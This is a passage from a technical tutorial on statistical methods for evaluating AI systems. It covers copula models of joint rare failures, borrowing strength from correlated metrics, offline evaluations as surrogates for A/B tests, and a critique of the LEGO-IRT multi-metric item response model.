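When one metric is pass/fail and the other is continuous, the data determine the copula along a whole line, at every percentile of the graded score and the one percentile set by the pass/fail threshold. The evaluator can group the runs by score and compare the pass rate in each group with the curve $\pi(y_2)$. If runs with a score of 3 pass 10% of the time instead of the predicted 33%, the Gaussian form is wrong. Moving the threshold of a yes/no metric also helps test the Gaussian form. The four prompts that Pan and colleagues used gave each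 model several refusal rates. If the latent correlation stays the same at all of them, that is some evidence for the Gaussian form, provided the prompts changed only the model's caution.

### Rare failures that come together

The Gaussian copula makes an optimistic assumption about extreme events. If both metrics fail at the same rate $q$ and the copula's correlation is below 1, the probability that the second metric fails on a run where the first has failed approaches zero as $q$ does. Statisticians say that such a copula has no tail dependence.

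The t copula instead divides both hidden normal scores by one shared random number, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally very small. When it is small, both scores become extreme on the same run. For an agent, a small value could represent a corrupted session in which everything goes wrong. Joint extremes are more common with fewer degrees of freedom. The table compares the two copulas at a latent correlation of 0.6, with 4 degrees of freedom for the t copula. The last three columns give the probability that the second metric fails on a run where the first has failed.

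| Failure rate of each metric | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 45% |
| 1% | 1% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 33% |
| Limit as the rate approaches zero | 0% | 0% | 31% |

If two failures each occur on 1% of runs, both occur together on 0.19% of runs under the Gaussian copula and 0.35% under the t copula, nearly twice as often. If each occurs on 0.1% of runs, the joint rate is more than three times as high under the t copula. The two copulas differ little when each failure occurs on 10% of runs, so a model that fits common failures well can be badly wrong about rare ones.

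*An one-factor copula mixed model for joint meta-analysis of multiple diagnostic tests* (Nikoloulopoulos, 2020) compares several other copulas, which place the dependence elsewhere. The Clayton copula has tail dependence only at the low end, so very low scores coincide more often than very high ones. The t copula has equal tail dependence at both ends, and the Frank copula has none at either. The paper describes the normal copula's tail dependence as "intermediate" because joint failures vanish in the limit but remain far more common than under independence, as the table shows. Its model links every metric to one hidden factor and allows a different copula for each link. Tail dependence in the links carries over to the metrics. With five metrics, the model needs five dependence parameters, while a full correlation matrix has ten.

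The best-known example of trouble with rare joint failures comes from credit markets. In 2000 David Li proposed the Gaussian copula as a model of how borrowers default together, and banks adopted it to price securities backed by pools of loans. They divided a pool's losses into layers, and the safest layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted at once. With a moderate correlation, the Gaussian copula gave this an extremely low probability. From 2007 falling house prices in the United States pushed many borrowers into default at the same time, and layers with the highest credit ratings lost much of their value. The copula was only one cause. The models' default rates and correlations came largely from years of rising house prices, so a different copula with the same inputs would still have understated the losses.

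The office agent's 1,000 runs would be too few to choose between the Gaussian and t copulas for two failures that each have a 1% rate. The runs should contain about 2 joint failures under the Gaussian copula and 3 or 4 under the t copula, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 runs, the expected numbers would be 19 and 35, but the evaluator could then estimate the joint rate by counting, without a copula. With fewer runs, the evaluator can report the joint failure rate under both copulas, here 0.19% to 0.35%. Without any assumption about the dependence, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

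## How much a second outcome tells about the first

The copula models changed the estimated rate of joint failures but left each metric's own pass rate or mean unchanged. A second metric can sometimes make the estimate of the first more precise. How much it helps depends on how strongly the two metrics are correlated, at which level they are correlated, and how much data there already is for the first.

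### What a perfectly known second score is worth

Suppose the true scores of comparable systems on two metrics follow a bivariate normal distribution, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and system-level correlation $\rho$. The first true score is then the sum of a part that follows the second and an independent remainder:

$$\theta_1 = \mu_1 + \rho\,\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}(\theta_2-\mu_2) + \varepsilon.$$

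The middle term has variance $\rho^2\tau_1^2$. The total must be $\tau_1^2$, so $\varepsilon$ has variance $\tau_1^2(1-\rho^2)$. An evaluator who knows $\theta_2$ exactly is uncertain only about $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\theta_1 \mid \theta_2) = \tau_1^2(1-\rho^2).$$

The system's own result on the first metric, with sampling error $s$, then adds its precision in the same way as in partial pooling, so the posterior variance is

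$$\left(\frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{1}{\tau_1^2(1-\rho^2)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The table gives the posterior standard deviation in percentage points when $\tau_1$ is 10. The middle row is roughly the 12-item safety test.

| Sampling error of the first score | First score alone | Second known, ρ = 0.5 | Second known, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.47 | 4.33 | 3.84 |
| 13 points | 7.93 | 7.21 | 5.45 |
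| No data on the first metric | 10 | 8.66 | 6 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the prior variance, and the system's own data had already made most of the prior irrelevant. At a pass rate of 70%, a test needs 84 items to have a sampling error of 5 points. Knowing the second score perfectly then adds as much information as seven extra items if $\rho$ is 0.5, or 37 if it is 0.8. At the lower correlation, it would usually be simpler to write the seven items than to use the second score.

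The second score also changes the estimate of the first. If the second score is one standard deviation above average and the correlation is 0.8, the expected first score rises by 8 points before the first test is run. After that test, which has a sampling error of 5 points, the second score raises the final estimate by 3.3 points.

The second true score is only estimated. If the estimate has a sampling error $s_2$, independent of the first score's error, $\rho^2$ shrinks to $\rho^2\tau_2^2/(\tau_2^2+s_2^2)$. With both spreads at 10 points, both errors at 5 and a correlation of 0.8, the posterior standard deviation of the first true score is 4.07, compared with 3.84 if the second true score were known exactly.

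When both metrics come from the same runs, their errors are also correlated, which can completely cancel the gain from the second metric. If the errors in this example also correlate at 0.8, the posterior standard deviation returns to 4.47, its value without the second metric. A high second score could mean that the system is good, which is a reason to raise the estimate of the first. It could also mean that the sample of items and runs was lucky, which is a reason to lower the estimate because the first score is probably too high as well. When the correlation and the ratio of spreads are the same at both levels, these two adjustments cancel.

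With the sampling errors added, this is the two-level model of clinical trials, which medical researchers call bivariate random-effects meta-analysis:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} y_{1i}\\ y_{2i}\end{pmatrix} \sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{1i}\\ \theta_{2i}\end{pmatrix}, S_i\right), \qquad
\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{1i}\\ \theta_{2i}\end{pmatrix} \sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu_1\\ \mu_2\end{pmatrix}, \Omega\right).
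$$

The matrix $S_i$ holds the sampling variances and covariance within study $i$, and $\Omega$ holds the variances and covariance of the true effects across studies. *Use of copula to model within‐study association in bivariate meta‐analysis* explains that the true effects can be correlated because studies differ in their populations and doses. Nikoloulopoulos describes the usual version for counts, in which the logits of the underlying rates have the normal distribution.

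### When every run has both scores

Clinical trials often measure both outcomes on every patient, in which case joint modelling adds little to the estimate of either. *Multivariate meta-analysis using individual participant data* reports that, with complete data, a joint model of two continuous outcomes gives nearly the same treatment effects and standard errors as two separate models. Arnold Zellner showed in 1962 that fitting two linear regressions jointly gives exactly the same coefficients as fitting them separately if both outcomes are complete and have the same explanatory variables. An evaluator who wants only the average of each metric has no explanatory variables, so with complete scores the joint estimates are just the two averages.

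*Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes* (Martin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compares six ways of predicting the joint risk that a patient will have both of two events. In the two simplest, the analyst predicts each event separately and multiplies the probabilities. The other four model the dependence between the events, for example by treating the four combinations of outcomes as categories, or by giving each patient two correlated hidden normal scores, as the Gaussian copula does.

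In simulations with 5,000 patients, one event happened to 29% and the other to 23%. All six methods predicted each event's risk about equally well. But as the correlation between the hidden scores increased from 0 to 0.95, the share of patients with both events rose from 6.5% to 16.1%. The methods that multiply the two separate risks increasingly underestimated this share.

The separate models also underestimated the risk of both events in records of 24,459 intensive-care admissions, where the events were kidney injury (16.1%) and a stay of at least five days (20.3%). The events correlated at only 0.08, but both happened in 4.46% of admissions, over a third more often than the 3.27% expected from multiplying the two overall rates. Patient characteristics such as age and blood tests didn't fully explain the excess, because the separate models included them and still predicted too few joint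 events. One of the joint methods adds a correlation term directly to the product of the two risks, which limits how strong the correlation can be, and in the simulations its predictions became inaccurate at high correlations.

Joint modelling can also help with complete data when the metric combines several measurements. Some trials count a patient as a responder only if several measurements all pass their thresholds. *Employing a latent variable framework to improve efficiency in composite endpoint analysis* models the underlying measurements together instead of analysing the final yes or no. In one trial, this estimated the treatment effect 2.5 times more precisely. The extra information comes from how far each patient was from the thresholds, which the yes/no result discards. The method assumes joint normality, and its estimates were biased in simulations that violated this assumption.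 The same approach would suit an agent that must stay under both a cost limit and a time limit, though the distributions would again need to be checked.

### When some outcomes are missing

Teixeira-Pinto and Normand (2009), in *Correlated Bivariate Continuous and Binary Outcomes*, describe several joint methods for outcomes on different scales, which analysts usually model separately. Their follow-up, Teixeira-Pinto and Normand (2011), in *Missing Data in Regression Models for Non-Commensurate Multiple Outcomes*, applies such methods to incomplete data. Their main model gives each person a hidden normal variable $u_i$ that affects both outcomes:

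$$
\Phi^{-1}\big(P(y_{1i}=1 \mid u_i)\big) = a_1 + u_i, \qquad y_{2i} = a_2 + \lambda u_i + e_i.
$$

The full version adds explanatory variables to both equations. Someone with both outcomes contributes the joint probability of the pair to the likelihood, and someone with one outcome contributes the probability of that outcome alone. No further correction is needed if the data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing depends only on what the analyst has recorded.

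They simulated 1,000 datasets of 400 people each, with a correlation of 0.8 between the underlying scores, and deleted about a quarter of the continuous outcomes. People whose binary result was a failure were much more likely to lose their continuous one. Separate models then saw mostly successes. They put the intercept of the continuous outcome at 6.5 on average, when the true value was 5, and a treatment-like effect at 8.7 instead of 10. The joint model averaged 5.0 and 10.0. In the results table, its mean squared error was lower by a factor of about eight for the intercept and four for the effect. (The text of the paper says four and six, which does not match.)

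Most of that improvement came from removing bias, and the standard errors for those two coefficients were only 2% to 4% lower. They were about 15% lower for the coefficients of two variables that each affected only one outcome. One of these coefficients was for the binary outcome, which had no missing values, so joint modelling can be worthwhile even for a complete metric when the outcomes have different explanatory variables.

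Correlation between the outcomes matters less when missingness does not depend on either of them. *Handling incomplete correlated continuous and binary outcomes in meta‐analysis* simulated outcomes whose missingness depended only on patients' characteristics. Dropping every patient with incomplete data gave biased results, and in one setting the joint 95% intervals contained the truth only 75% of the time. Filling in missing values from the patients' characteristics fixed this. Also using the other outcome did not improve the results further, even when the two were highly correlated, and a full joint model had only slightly smaller errors.

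### An expert score for some of the runs

AI evaluators create missing outcomes on purpose, because automatic scores are cheap and expert scores are not. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 different tasks once each. An automatic judge scores every run, and experts mark a random 100 of them from 0 to 10. Survey statisticians call this double sampling. Under a joint normal model with vague priors, the estimate of the mean expert mark is

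$$\hat\mu = \bar y_n + b\,(\bar x_N - \bar x_n).$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the average expert mark on the $n = 100$ marked runs, $\bar x_n$ is their average automatic score, $\bar x_N$ is the average automatic score on all $N = 1{,}000$, and $b$ is the slope of expert marks on automatic scores. If the 100 runs happened to be worse than usual according to the judge, the formula raises the expert average to compensate. Apart from a small extra error from estimating $b$, the variance is

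$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{N}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the expert marks and $r$ the correlation between the two scores across runs. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 2.

| Correlation r | Standard error of the mean mark | Expert marks needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 129 |
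| 0.8 | 0.130 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.104 | 369 |

As in the table of true scores, moderate correlations bring small gains. The pass/fail script with a latent correlation of 0.6 had an ordinary correlation of only 0.42 with quality, which would make 100 expert marks as informative as 119. At $r = 0.8$, even an unlimited number of automatic scores would make the 100 marks no more informative than 278.

This design suits a single system because $r$ is a correlation across that system's own runs, combining item-level and run-level correlation. The 100 runs with both scores are enough to estimate $r$, so no other system is needed. The judge doesn't have to be right either. If it gives every run two points too many, the error cancels in $\bar x_N - \bar x_n$. A judge whose scores track the experts' poorly lowers $r$ and adds little precision, but the estimate stays approximately unbiased as long as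 the experts mark a random sample.

Evaluators may prefer to send experts the runs that look bad. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 runs pass an automatic check and would get an average expert mark of 7, while the 400 failures would average 4, so the true mean is 5.8. If experts mark a fifth of the passes and four fifths of the failures, the plain average of their marks is 4.8. A joint model recovers 5.8 because the selection depended only on the automatic result, which every run has. If a colleague had instead skimmed the transcripts and picked the alarming ones, the selection would depend on information missing from the model, and the correction would fail.

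### Priors for the correlation across systems

A second outcome can be an automatic score on the same runs or a separate test with its own items. A separate test can inform the first outcome only through the system-level correlation $\rho$, which can't be estimated from a single system. The prior for $\rho$ therefore determines how much the scores on one metric affect the estimate for the other.

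Martin and colleagues gave the correlation between their two patient outcomes a uniform prior from −1 to 1, but they suggest that a range from 0 to 1 would suit most medical applications because such correlations are usually positive. In support, they cite Burke, Bujkiewicz and Riley's 2018 study of priors for the between-study correlation.

A short calculation shows what each choice does. Suppose the means and spreads are known, and average over the prior for $\rho$. Across systems, the variance of the first true score given the second is then on average

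$$\tau_1^2\big(1 - E[\rho]^2\big),$$

so only the prior *mean* of the correlation counts. A uniform prior from −1 to 1 has mean zero, and the second score brings no gain on average. It is not harmless in every case, though. For a system two standard deviations from the mean on the second metric, this prior doubles the variance of the first, because the model allows for a large shift in either direction.

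A uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the correlation has mean 0.5 and leads, on average, to as much borrowing as a correlation known to be exactly 0.5. If the second score is one standard deviation above average and $\tau_1$ is 10, the expected first score rises by 5 points. An analyst who chose the prior only to rule out negative values may not have intended this much borrowing. In medicine, experience at least supports a positive sign, but the sign may be unknown for refusals and harm in AI agents.

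### When an offline test can replace a live one

Instead of choosing a prior, one can estimate the correlation from many past systems. Companies that keep changing an AI product could have the data for this. Before they release a change, they can run an offline evaluation on a fixed set of tasks. They can also run an A/B test, which compares the results from two random groups of users, one given the old version and the other the new. A/B tests are slow, so companies would like to know when the offline result is enough.

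*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, Spotify, 2026) treats this as the problem of surrogate endpoints in medicine, where an early outcome such as tumour shrinkage stands in for survival. Each change to the product corresponds to a clinical trial, with a true effect $\delta_S$ on the offline score and $\delta_Y$ on the live outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that $\delta_S$ predicts $\delta_Y$ across changes. This is a system-level correlation between *differences* in true scores from one version to the next.

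As in the breast cancer trials, a correlation across users or runs does not guarantee a correlation across changes to the system. Suppose that, within every version of a customer support agent, replies with higher marks solve more customers' problems. A new version writes better replies but takes a minute longer over each, and many customers leave. The average mark rises, but the share of solved problems falls. The delay is the same for every reply within a version, so it does not affect the correlation within either version.

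Even a stricter condition at the level of users doesn't guarantee that a change's effect on the offline score predicts its effect on the live outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that once we know a good surrogate, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome. Schultzberg constructs a counterexample in which this condition holds within every change. Changes raise the score by 1 or 2 points and, independently of that, raise or lower the live outcome by 1. Within each change, the outcome depends on the version only through the score, but the slope of that relation differs from change to change. A change that raises the score by 2 is therefore equally likely to raise or lower the outcome. He also constructs the reverse case, in which the two effects are always identical but Prentice's condition fails because the measured score is only a noisy measure of what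 the change did.

The user-level correlation between the usual offline evaluation and a live outcome is undefined, because the evaluation scores the system on prepared tasks, while the live outcome is measured on real users.

### The rule for releasing a change

The proposed model is the bivariate normal one, with changes as the exchangeable units. Let $x$ be the measured offline effect of a new change and $\sigma_S^2$ its sampling variance. Write $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ for the average effects of past changes, and $\Omega_{SS}$, $\Omega_{YY}$ and $\Omega_{SY}$ for the variances and covariance of their true effects. The live effect is then normal with mean and variance

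$$
m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}(x-\mu_S), \qquad v = \Omega_{YY} - \frac{\Omega_{SY}^2}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}.
$$

If the offline effect has no sampling error, $v$ becomes $\Omega_{YY}(1-\rho^2)$, the formula derived above. The firm releases the change without an A/B test if the probability of a zero or negative live effect, $\Phi(-m(x)/\sqrt v)$, is at most a chosen limit such as 10%. It drops the change if the probability of a positive effect is at most that same limit, and otherwise it runs an A/B test.

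Noise in the measured offline and live effects of past changes makes their correlation look too weak. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support agent, the offline effect explains 60% of the variance in the true live effect ($\rho^2 = 0.6$). Sampling error accounts for 20% of the variance in the measured offline effects and 50% in the measured live effects, so the observed figure is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 24%. Subtracting the known sampling variances before calculating the correlation removes most of this distortion. In simulations with 200 past changes and a true $\rho^2$ of 50%, where half of each measured variance was noise, the raw estimate was too low by 37 percentage points on average, and the corrected estimate was too high by 3. Individual corrected estimates still had a typical error of 17 points.

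If the parameters were known, the example firm would release any change that improved the offline score by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject any that lowered it by at least 3.02 points. It would therefore release 14% of changes and reject 6% without an A/B test. The other 80% would still need one, even though the correlation between true effects is 0.77, which is higher than most evaluators can expect.

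Estimating the parameters adds another risk. In simulations with the same strength of relation and a 5% limit on harmful releases, the average rate of harmful releases was about 3%. But the rule exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated histories with 100 changes and in 6% of those with 400.

### A trial on headlines

The only real data in the paper come from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. The AI system here is the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The live outcome was how often readers clicked. After exclusions, Schultzberg had one pair of headlines from each of 183 experiments.

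Both effects were measured fairly precisely, with real differences accounting for 93% of the variance in the ratings and 74% of the variance in the clicks. After correction for measurement error, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variance in the effect on clicks. By the variance formula, even a perfectly measured rating would reduce the standard deviation of the click effect by about 1%. Under the fitted rule, a headline could be released untested only if it improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test.

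That decision is right for these data, but a weak relation was to be expected, because a headline that gives away the point of an article is clear but leaves less reason to click. The result is therefore only weak evidence about offline evaluations designed to match the live outcome, and the paper has no data on changes to an AI product. It does show that measuring two metrics precisely doesn't make one informative about the other if they are only weakly correlated.

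### What can go wrong with past launches

Predicting a new change's live outcome from its offline score depends on the change being exchangeable with the old ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that is absent within each kind. If model swaps tend to improve both metrics and prompt edits tend to worsen both, the offline score will seem to predict the live outcome, even if it predicts nothing among swaps or among edits. In one constructed example, the explained variance is zero within each of two groups and 81% when they are combined. Comparisons across whole language models are the extreme case, because the models differ so much in general ability that a benchmark may rank them correctly and still not predict the effect of a prompt edit.

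The record of past changes can mislead in other ways:

- Firms often A/B test only the changes that did well offline. Subtracting the usual noise from such a narrow range can remove more variance than there is, and in one example the estimate came out as a perfect correlation when the true explained variance was 60%.
- If the offline score and the live outcome come from the same user sessions, their errors are correlated. An error correlation of 0.5 pushed the estimate from 60% to 98%.
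- When a fifth of the changes secretly followed a weaker relation, the estimate of the overall correlation was about right, but 26% of the releases were harmful against a limit of 10%.

An automatic judge adds a bias that more tasks cannot remove. In the support agent example, a new version raises the actual share of good replies by 2 points, but its style makes the judge 3 points less likely to recognise a good reply, so the measured effect is −0.25 points. Expert labels would correct this if they covered a sample of replies from both versions, as in the design with 100 expert marks, but not if they covered only the old version.

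Finally, once a firm releases high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer observes their live effects, so it can't check whether the rule still works for them. Schultzberg simulated a firm where the changes with the largest offline gains stopped helping users, as could happen if developers learned to optimize for the judge's scores. Harmful changes rose to 31% of releases, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations. When the firm also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96%.

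## Seven text metrics with correlations learned from seventy models

Few evaluators have a record of a hundred past launches, but anyone can run other companies' language models on the same test. The scores from those models can be used to estimate system-level correlations, which cannot be estimated from a single system. In *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated correlations between metrics from 70 language models. Their method, LEGO-IRT, can then score a new system from a few dozen items.

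The main example uses seven metrics for summaries and translations. All of them compare a system's text with a reference text and run from 0 to 1. BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and METEOR mostly count the words and phrases that the two texts share. The other three are BERTScore precision, recall and F1, which use a language model to compare the texts' meaning. F1 combines precision and recall.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

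LEGO-IRT builds on item response theory, which grew up in educational and psychological testing. The theory explains each answer by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when system $i$ passes item $j$ and 0 when it fails, the common two-parameter version is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij}=1) = a_j\theta_i - b_j.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are both 1, a system of ability 1 passes the item half the time and a system of ability 2 passes it 73% of the time. If both are 3, the first system still passes it half the time but the second passes it 95% of the time, so the item separates the two systems much better.

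The model accounts for difficulty, so results on different sets of items can be compared. A system that passes 60% of a hard set can have a higher estimated ability than one that passes 70% of an easy set.

For a graded metric, Liao and colleagues replace the pass probability with the score itself:

$$\text{logit}(Y_{ij}) \sim \text{Normal}(a_j\theta_i - b_j,\ \sigma_j),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the noise in item $j$'s scores. With $a=1$ and $b=1.5$, a system of ability 0.4 typically scores 0.25. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite logit, so an analyst has to adjust them slightly before fitting the model.

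### A general ability and seven offsets

With several metrics, LEGO-IRT divides ability into a general part $\psi_i$ and an offset $\zeta_{im}$ for each metric $m$:

$$\theta_{im} = \psi_i + \zeta_{im}, \qquad \psi_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,1), \qquad (\zeta_{i1},\dots,\zeta_{i7}) \sim N(0,\Sigma).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances of the offsets and their covariances across systems. Its correlation matrix $\Gamma$ has the LKJ prior that Alt and colleagues put on copula correlations, with density proportional to $|\Gamma|^{\eta-1}$. Values of $\eta$ above 1 favour weak correlations, and values between 0 and 1 favour strong ones. With seven metrics, 95% of the prior for any single correlation lies between −0.67 and 0.67 when $\eta=1$, and between −0.51 and 0.51 when $\eta=4$. Liao and colleagues don't state their value of $\eta$ or their prior for the sizes of the offsets.

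### What the study found

The 70 language models ranged from open models with half a billion parameters to GPT-5. They answered 8,918 items from five benchmarks: MMLU and CSQA (English multiple choice), Ceval (Chinese multiple choice), XSUM (summaries) and WMT20 (translations).

In one test, the researchers hid a tenth of the scores and predicted the missing BLEU scores from the rest. LEGO-IRT with BLEU alone predicted them better than simple averages by system or by item, and adding the other six metrics improved the predictions further. They report that modelling several metrics or benchmarks together reduced prediction error by at most 10%.

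To test how well they could score new systems, they held out five language models and estimated the item parameters from the other 65. For a held-out model, the prediction error on XSUM levelled off after about 50 items, roughly 3% of the benchmark. This test used a single metric, so the reduction in items needed came from knowing the items' difficulty, not from correlations between metrics.

LEGO-IRT also made the newcomers' rankings more stable. With random sets of 100 XSUM items, the standard deviation of a newcomer's rank error was 15 to 21 places using plain averages and 3 to 10 using LEGO-IRT. The gain on translation was smaller. The results table labels its average errors as absolute, but they must be signed, because their standard deviations are far too large for absolute values. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel, so GPT-4.1's average error on XSUM is only 0.1 places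 even though its typical error is about seven.

Liao and colleagues also compared general ability, $\psi$, with human preferences on LMArena, a website where people vote between two systems' answers. Across the 40 language models with votes, $\psi$ had a rank correlation of 0.836 with the LMArena score, compared with 0.812 for the average score on Ceval, 0.809 for MMLU and 0.615 for CSQA. This is weak evidence that $\psi$ is closer to human judgement, because with only 40 models a rough 95% interval for 0.836 runs from 0.70 to 0.91. General ability also draws on all three benchmarks, while each average score draws on one, and the study doesn't compare $\psi$ with a plain average of the three.

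### Scoring one new system

Suppose an evaluator has the item parameters and $\Sigma$ from the reference models and wants to score a new summariser. The evaluator has it summarise 50 articles and calculates all seven metrics for each summary.

Every score then gives a rough estimate of ability on its metric, $(\text{logit}(y)+b)/a$, with error $\sigma/a$. On an item with $a=1$ and $b=1.5$, a BLEU score of 0.25 gives an estimate of $-1.1+1.5=0.4$. The evaluator averages these estimates over the 50 items, weighting each by its precision $a^2/\sigma^2$. If $a$ and $\sigma$ are 1 for every item, the average has a standard error of 0.14.

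The correlations come in when the evaluator combines the seven averages. Let $\hat\theta$ be the list of averages and $D$ the diagonal matrix of their precisions. Before any data, the new system's abilities have covariance matrix $V = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \Sigma$, because all seven share $\psi$, which has variance 1. The posterior is normal with

$$\text{covariance } (V^{-1}+D)^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean } (V^{-1}+D)^{-1}D\,\hat\theta.$$

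This is the precision-weighted average from partial pooling, extended to several metrics. There is no such exact formula for pass/fail items, but with the item parameters fixed, the problem is a simple logistic regression.

Finally, the evaluator converts abilities back into scores. For each draw from the posterior, the software simulates a score on every item in the benchmark and averages those scores. The report can then give each metric, such as BLEU or BERTScore, on its original scale with its own interval.

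The learned correlations matter little when every metric has 50 results. If two metrics have uncorrelated offsets with a standard deviation of 0.5, their abilities correlate at 0.8, but using the second metric's results reduces the posterior standard deviation of the first metric's ability only from 0.140 to 0.138. If the first metric has only five results, because an expert has to supply them, and the second still has 50, the reduction is from 0.42 to 0.37. These figures assume that the two metrics' errors are independent.

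### The data fix the sum, not the split

The likelihood depends on the new system's general ability $\psi$ and its offsets $\zeta_m$ only through the sums $\psi+\zeta_m$. Adding 1 to $\psi$ and subtracting 1 from every offset leaves all predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the general ability from the offsets. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the offsets are determined only up to a common shift and rely on the prior to pull them towards zero.

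Bifactor models, which combine a general factor with group factors, do not always have this problem. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) gives a set of conditions for determining the parameters of such a model. One is that no two items in a group of three or more depend on the general and group factors in the same proportion. In LEGO-IRT, every item depends on both factors equally.

Suppose we know that the new system's total abilities are exactly 1.2 for BLEU and 0.4 for BERTScore. The table shows how four priors for the offsets would split these totals.

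| Standard deviation of offsets | Correlation of offsets | General ability | BLEU offset | BERTScore offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 ± 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.67 ± 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.04 |

The figure after ± is the posterior standard deviation that remains even with unlimited data. The totals and the difference of 0.8 between the two offsets are the same in every row, so an evaluator can safely report them. A claim that the system has a general ability of 0.7 depends partly on the prior.

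The reference models don't determine which row is right, either. Doubling every ability and halving every discrimination leaves all predictions the same. Because the model fixes the variance of $\psi$ at 1, the extra variance has to go into the offsets, which become more positively correlated. If two metrics' abilities correlate at 0.92 across systems, the offsets could have a correlation of −0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.23, or a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Both fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on the priors on discrimination and on the offsets.

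### Negative correlations between word overlap and meaning

This affects the study's most striking result, that the metrics' offsets correlate very differently from their average scores. Across the 70 language models, the average scores on all seven metrics are positively correlated, at 0.66 or more. But BLEU's offset has correlations of −0.35 to −0.81 with the offsets of the three BERTScores, and the two ROUGE metrics show the same pattern.

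Good systems do well on every metric, so raw scores can correlate positively even when the offsets left after removing general ability and difficulty correlate negatively. Among equally able systems, one that uses the reference's wording gains most on word-overlap metrics, while one that paraphrases well does relatively better on metrics of meaning. BLEU and BERTScore F1, for example, correlate at 0.92 in raw scores and −0.62 in offsets. The calculation above shows that both figures can hold if the offsets vary about a quarter as much as general ability.

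Offset correlations and raw correlations measure different things, though Liao and colleagues call the offset correlations the "true relationships" and the raw ones an overestimate. Predicting a new system's BLEU score from its BERTScore requires the correlation between total abilities, which is strongly positive. Liao and colleagues confuse the two again when they discuss languages. Average scores on MMLU and Ceval correlate at 0.78, but the offset correlation is almost zero, and they conclude that performance in one language doesn't directly translate to another.

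The grouping of the metrics is more trustworthy than the minus signs on the offset covariances. Giving general ability a smaller share of the variance would make all these covariances more positive but keep their order, so BLEU would still be closer to ROUGE than to BERTScore. Part of the grouping follows from how the metrics work. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L count overlap with the same reference, and F1 is calculated from precision and recall. *AI Cartography* (2026), which fits similar models to AI benchmarks, likewise notes that covariance left after accounting for a general factor may come from shared methods. Because the metrics overlap, general ability also depends on which ones are chosen. Three of the seven are versions of BERTScore, which gives meaning more weight than one version would.

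The printed equations give each item a single difficulty for all seven metrics, although the text says that difficulty can vary by metric. BERTScores are usually much higher than BLEU scores, so with a single difficulty the offsets would have to account for that gap in every system. They probably do. Within each of the 70 language models, the seven offsets have a standard deviation of about 2 or more, twice that of general ability. If offsets that large differed mainly from one system to another, the raw scores could not correlate at 0.9. A large positive BERTScore offset may therefore just mean that BERTScores are high for every system. Giving each metric its own item difficulties would remove this problem.

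### Seven scores from one summary

LEGO-IRT treats the seven scores of one summary as independent once the system's abilities and the item parameters are known. But a summary that is unusually good for its system and article tends to score well on several metrics at once. The model has no term for this run-level correlation.

The intervals for general ability can then be far too narrow. Suppose the offsets are negligible and the errors of any two metrics correlate at 0.6. With 50 summaries and $a=\sigma=1$, the model treats the errors in the 350 scores as independent and calculates a standard error of 0.053. The correct value is 0.115, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true ability only about 64% of the time. The intervals for single metrics are much less affected, because each depends mainly on its own 50 scores. The study tests predictions and rankings but not how often the intervals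 contain the true values, so it could not have detected this problem.

Replacing the separate noise terms with a covariance matrix for the seven errors fixes this. The new system's own summaries are enough to estimate the matrix, because each has all seven scores. The model could then use a summary's ROUGE score directly to predict that summary's missing BLEU score, whereas LEGO-IRT can use it only through the system's overall abilities and the item's difficulty.

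### When the new system is stronger

Using fixed parameters also assumes that the new system is exchangeable with the reference models. Its abilities must come from the same distribution, and the items must be hard or easy for it in the same way.

With 50 items, the assumed distribution of abilities has little effect. For a system with an ability of 3, far above the average of 0, this prior lowers the estimate by only 0.06 if $a=\sigma=1$. Wrong item parameters are a greater risk. If all the reference models failed a pass/fail item, we know that it is hard but not how hard, so the estimate of its difficulty relies on the prior for item difficulty. A stronger system may pass many such items, and its estimated ability will then depend on guesses about their difficulty.

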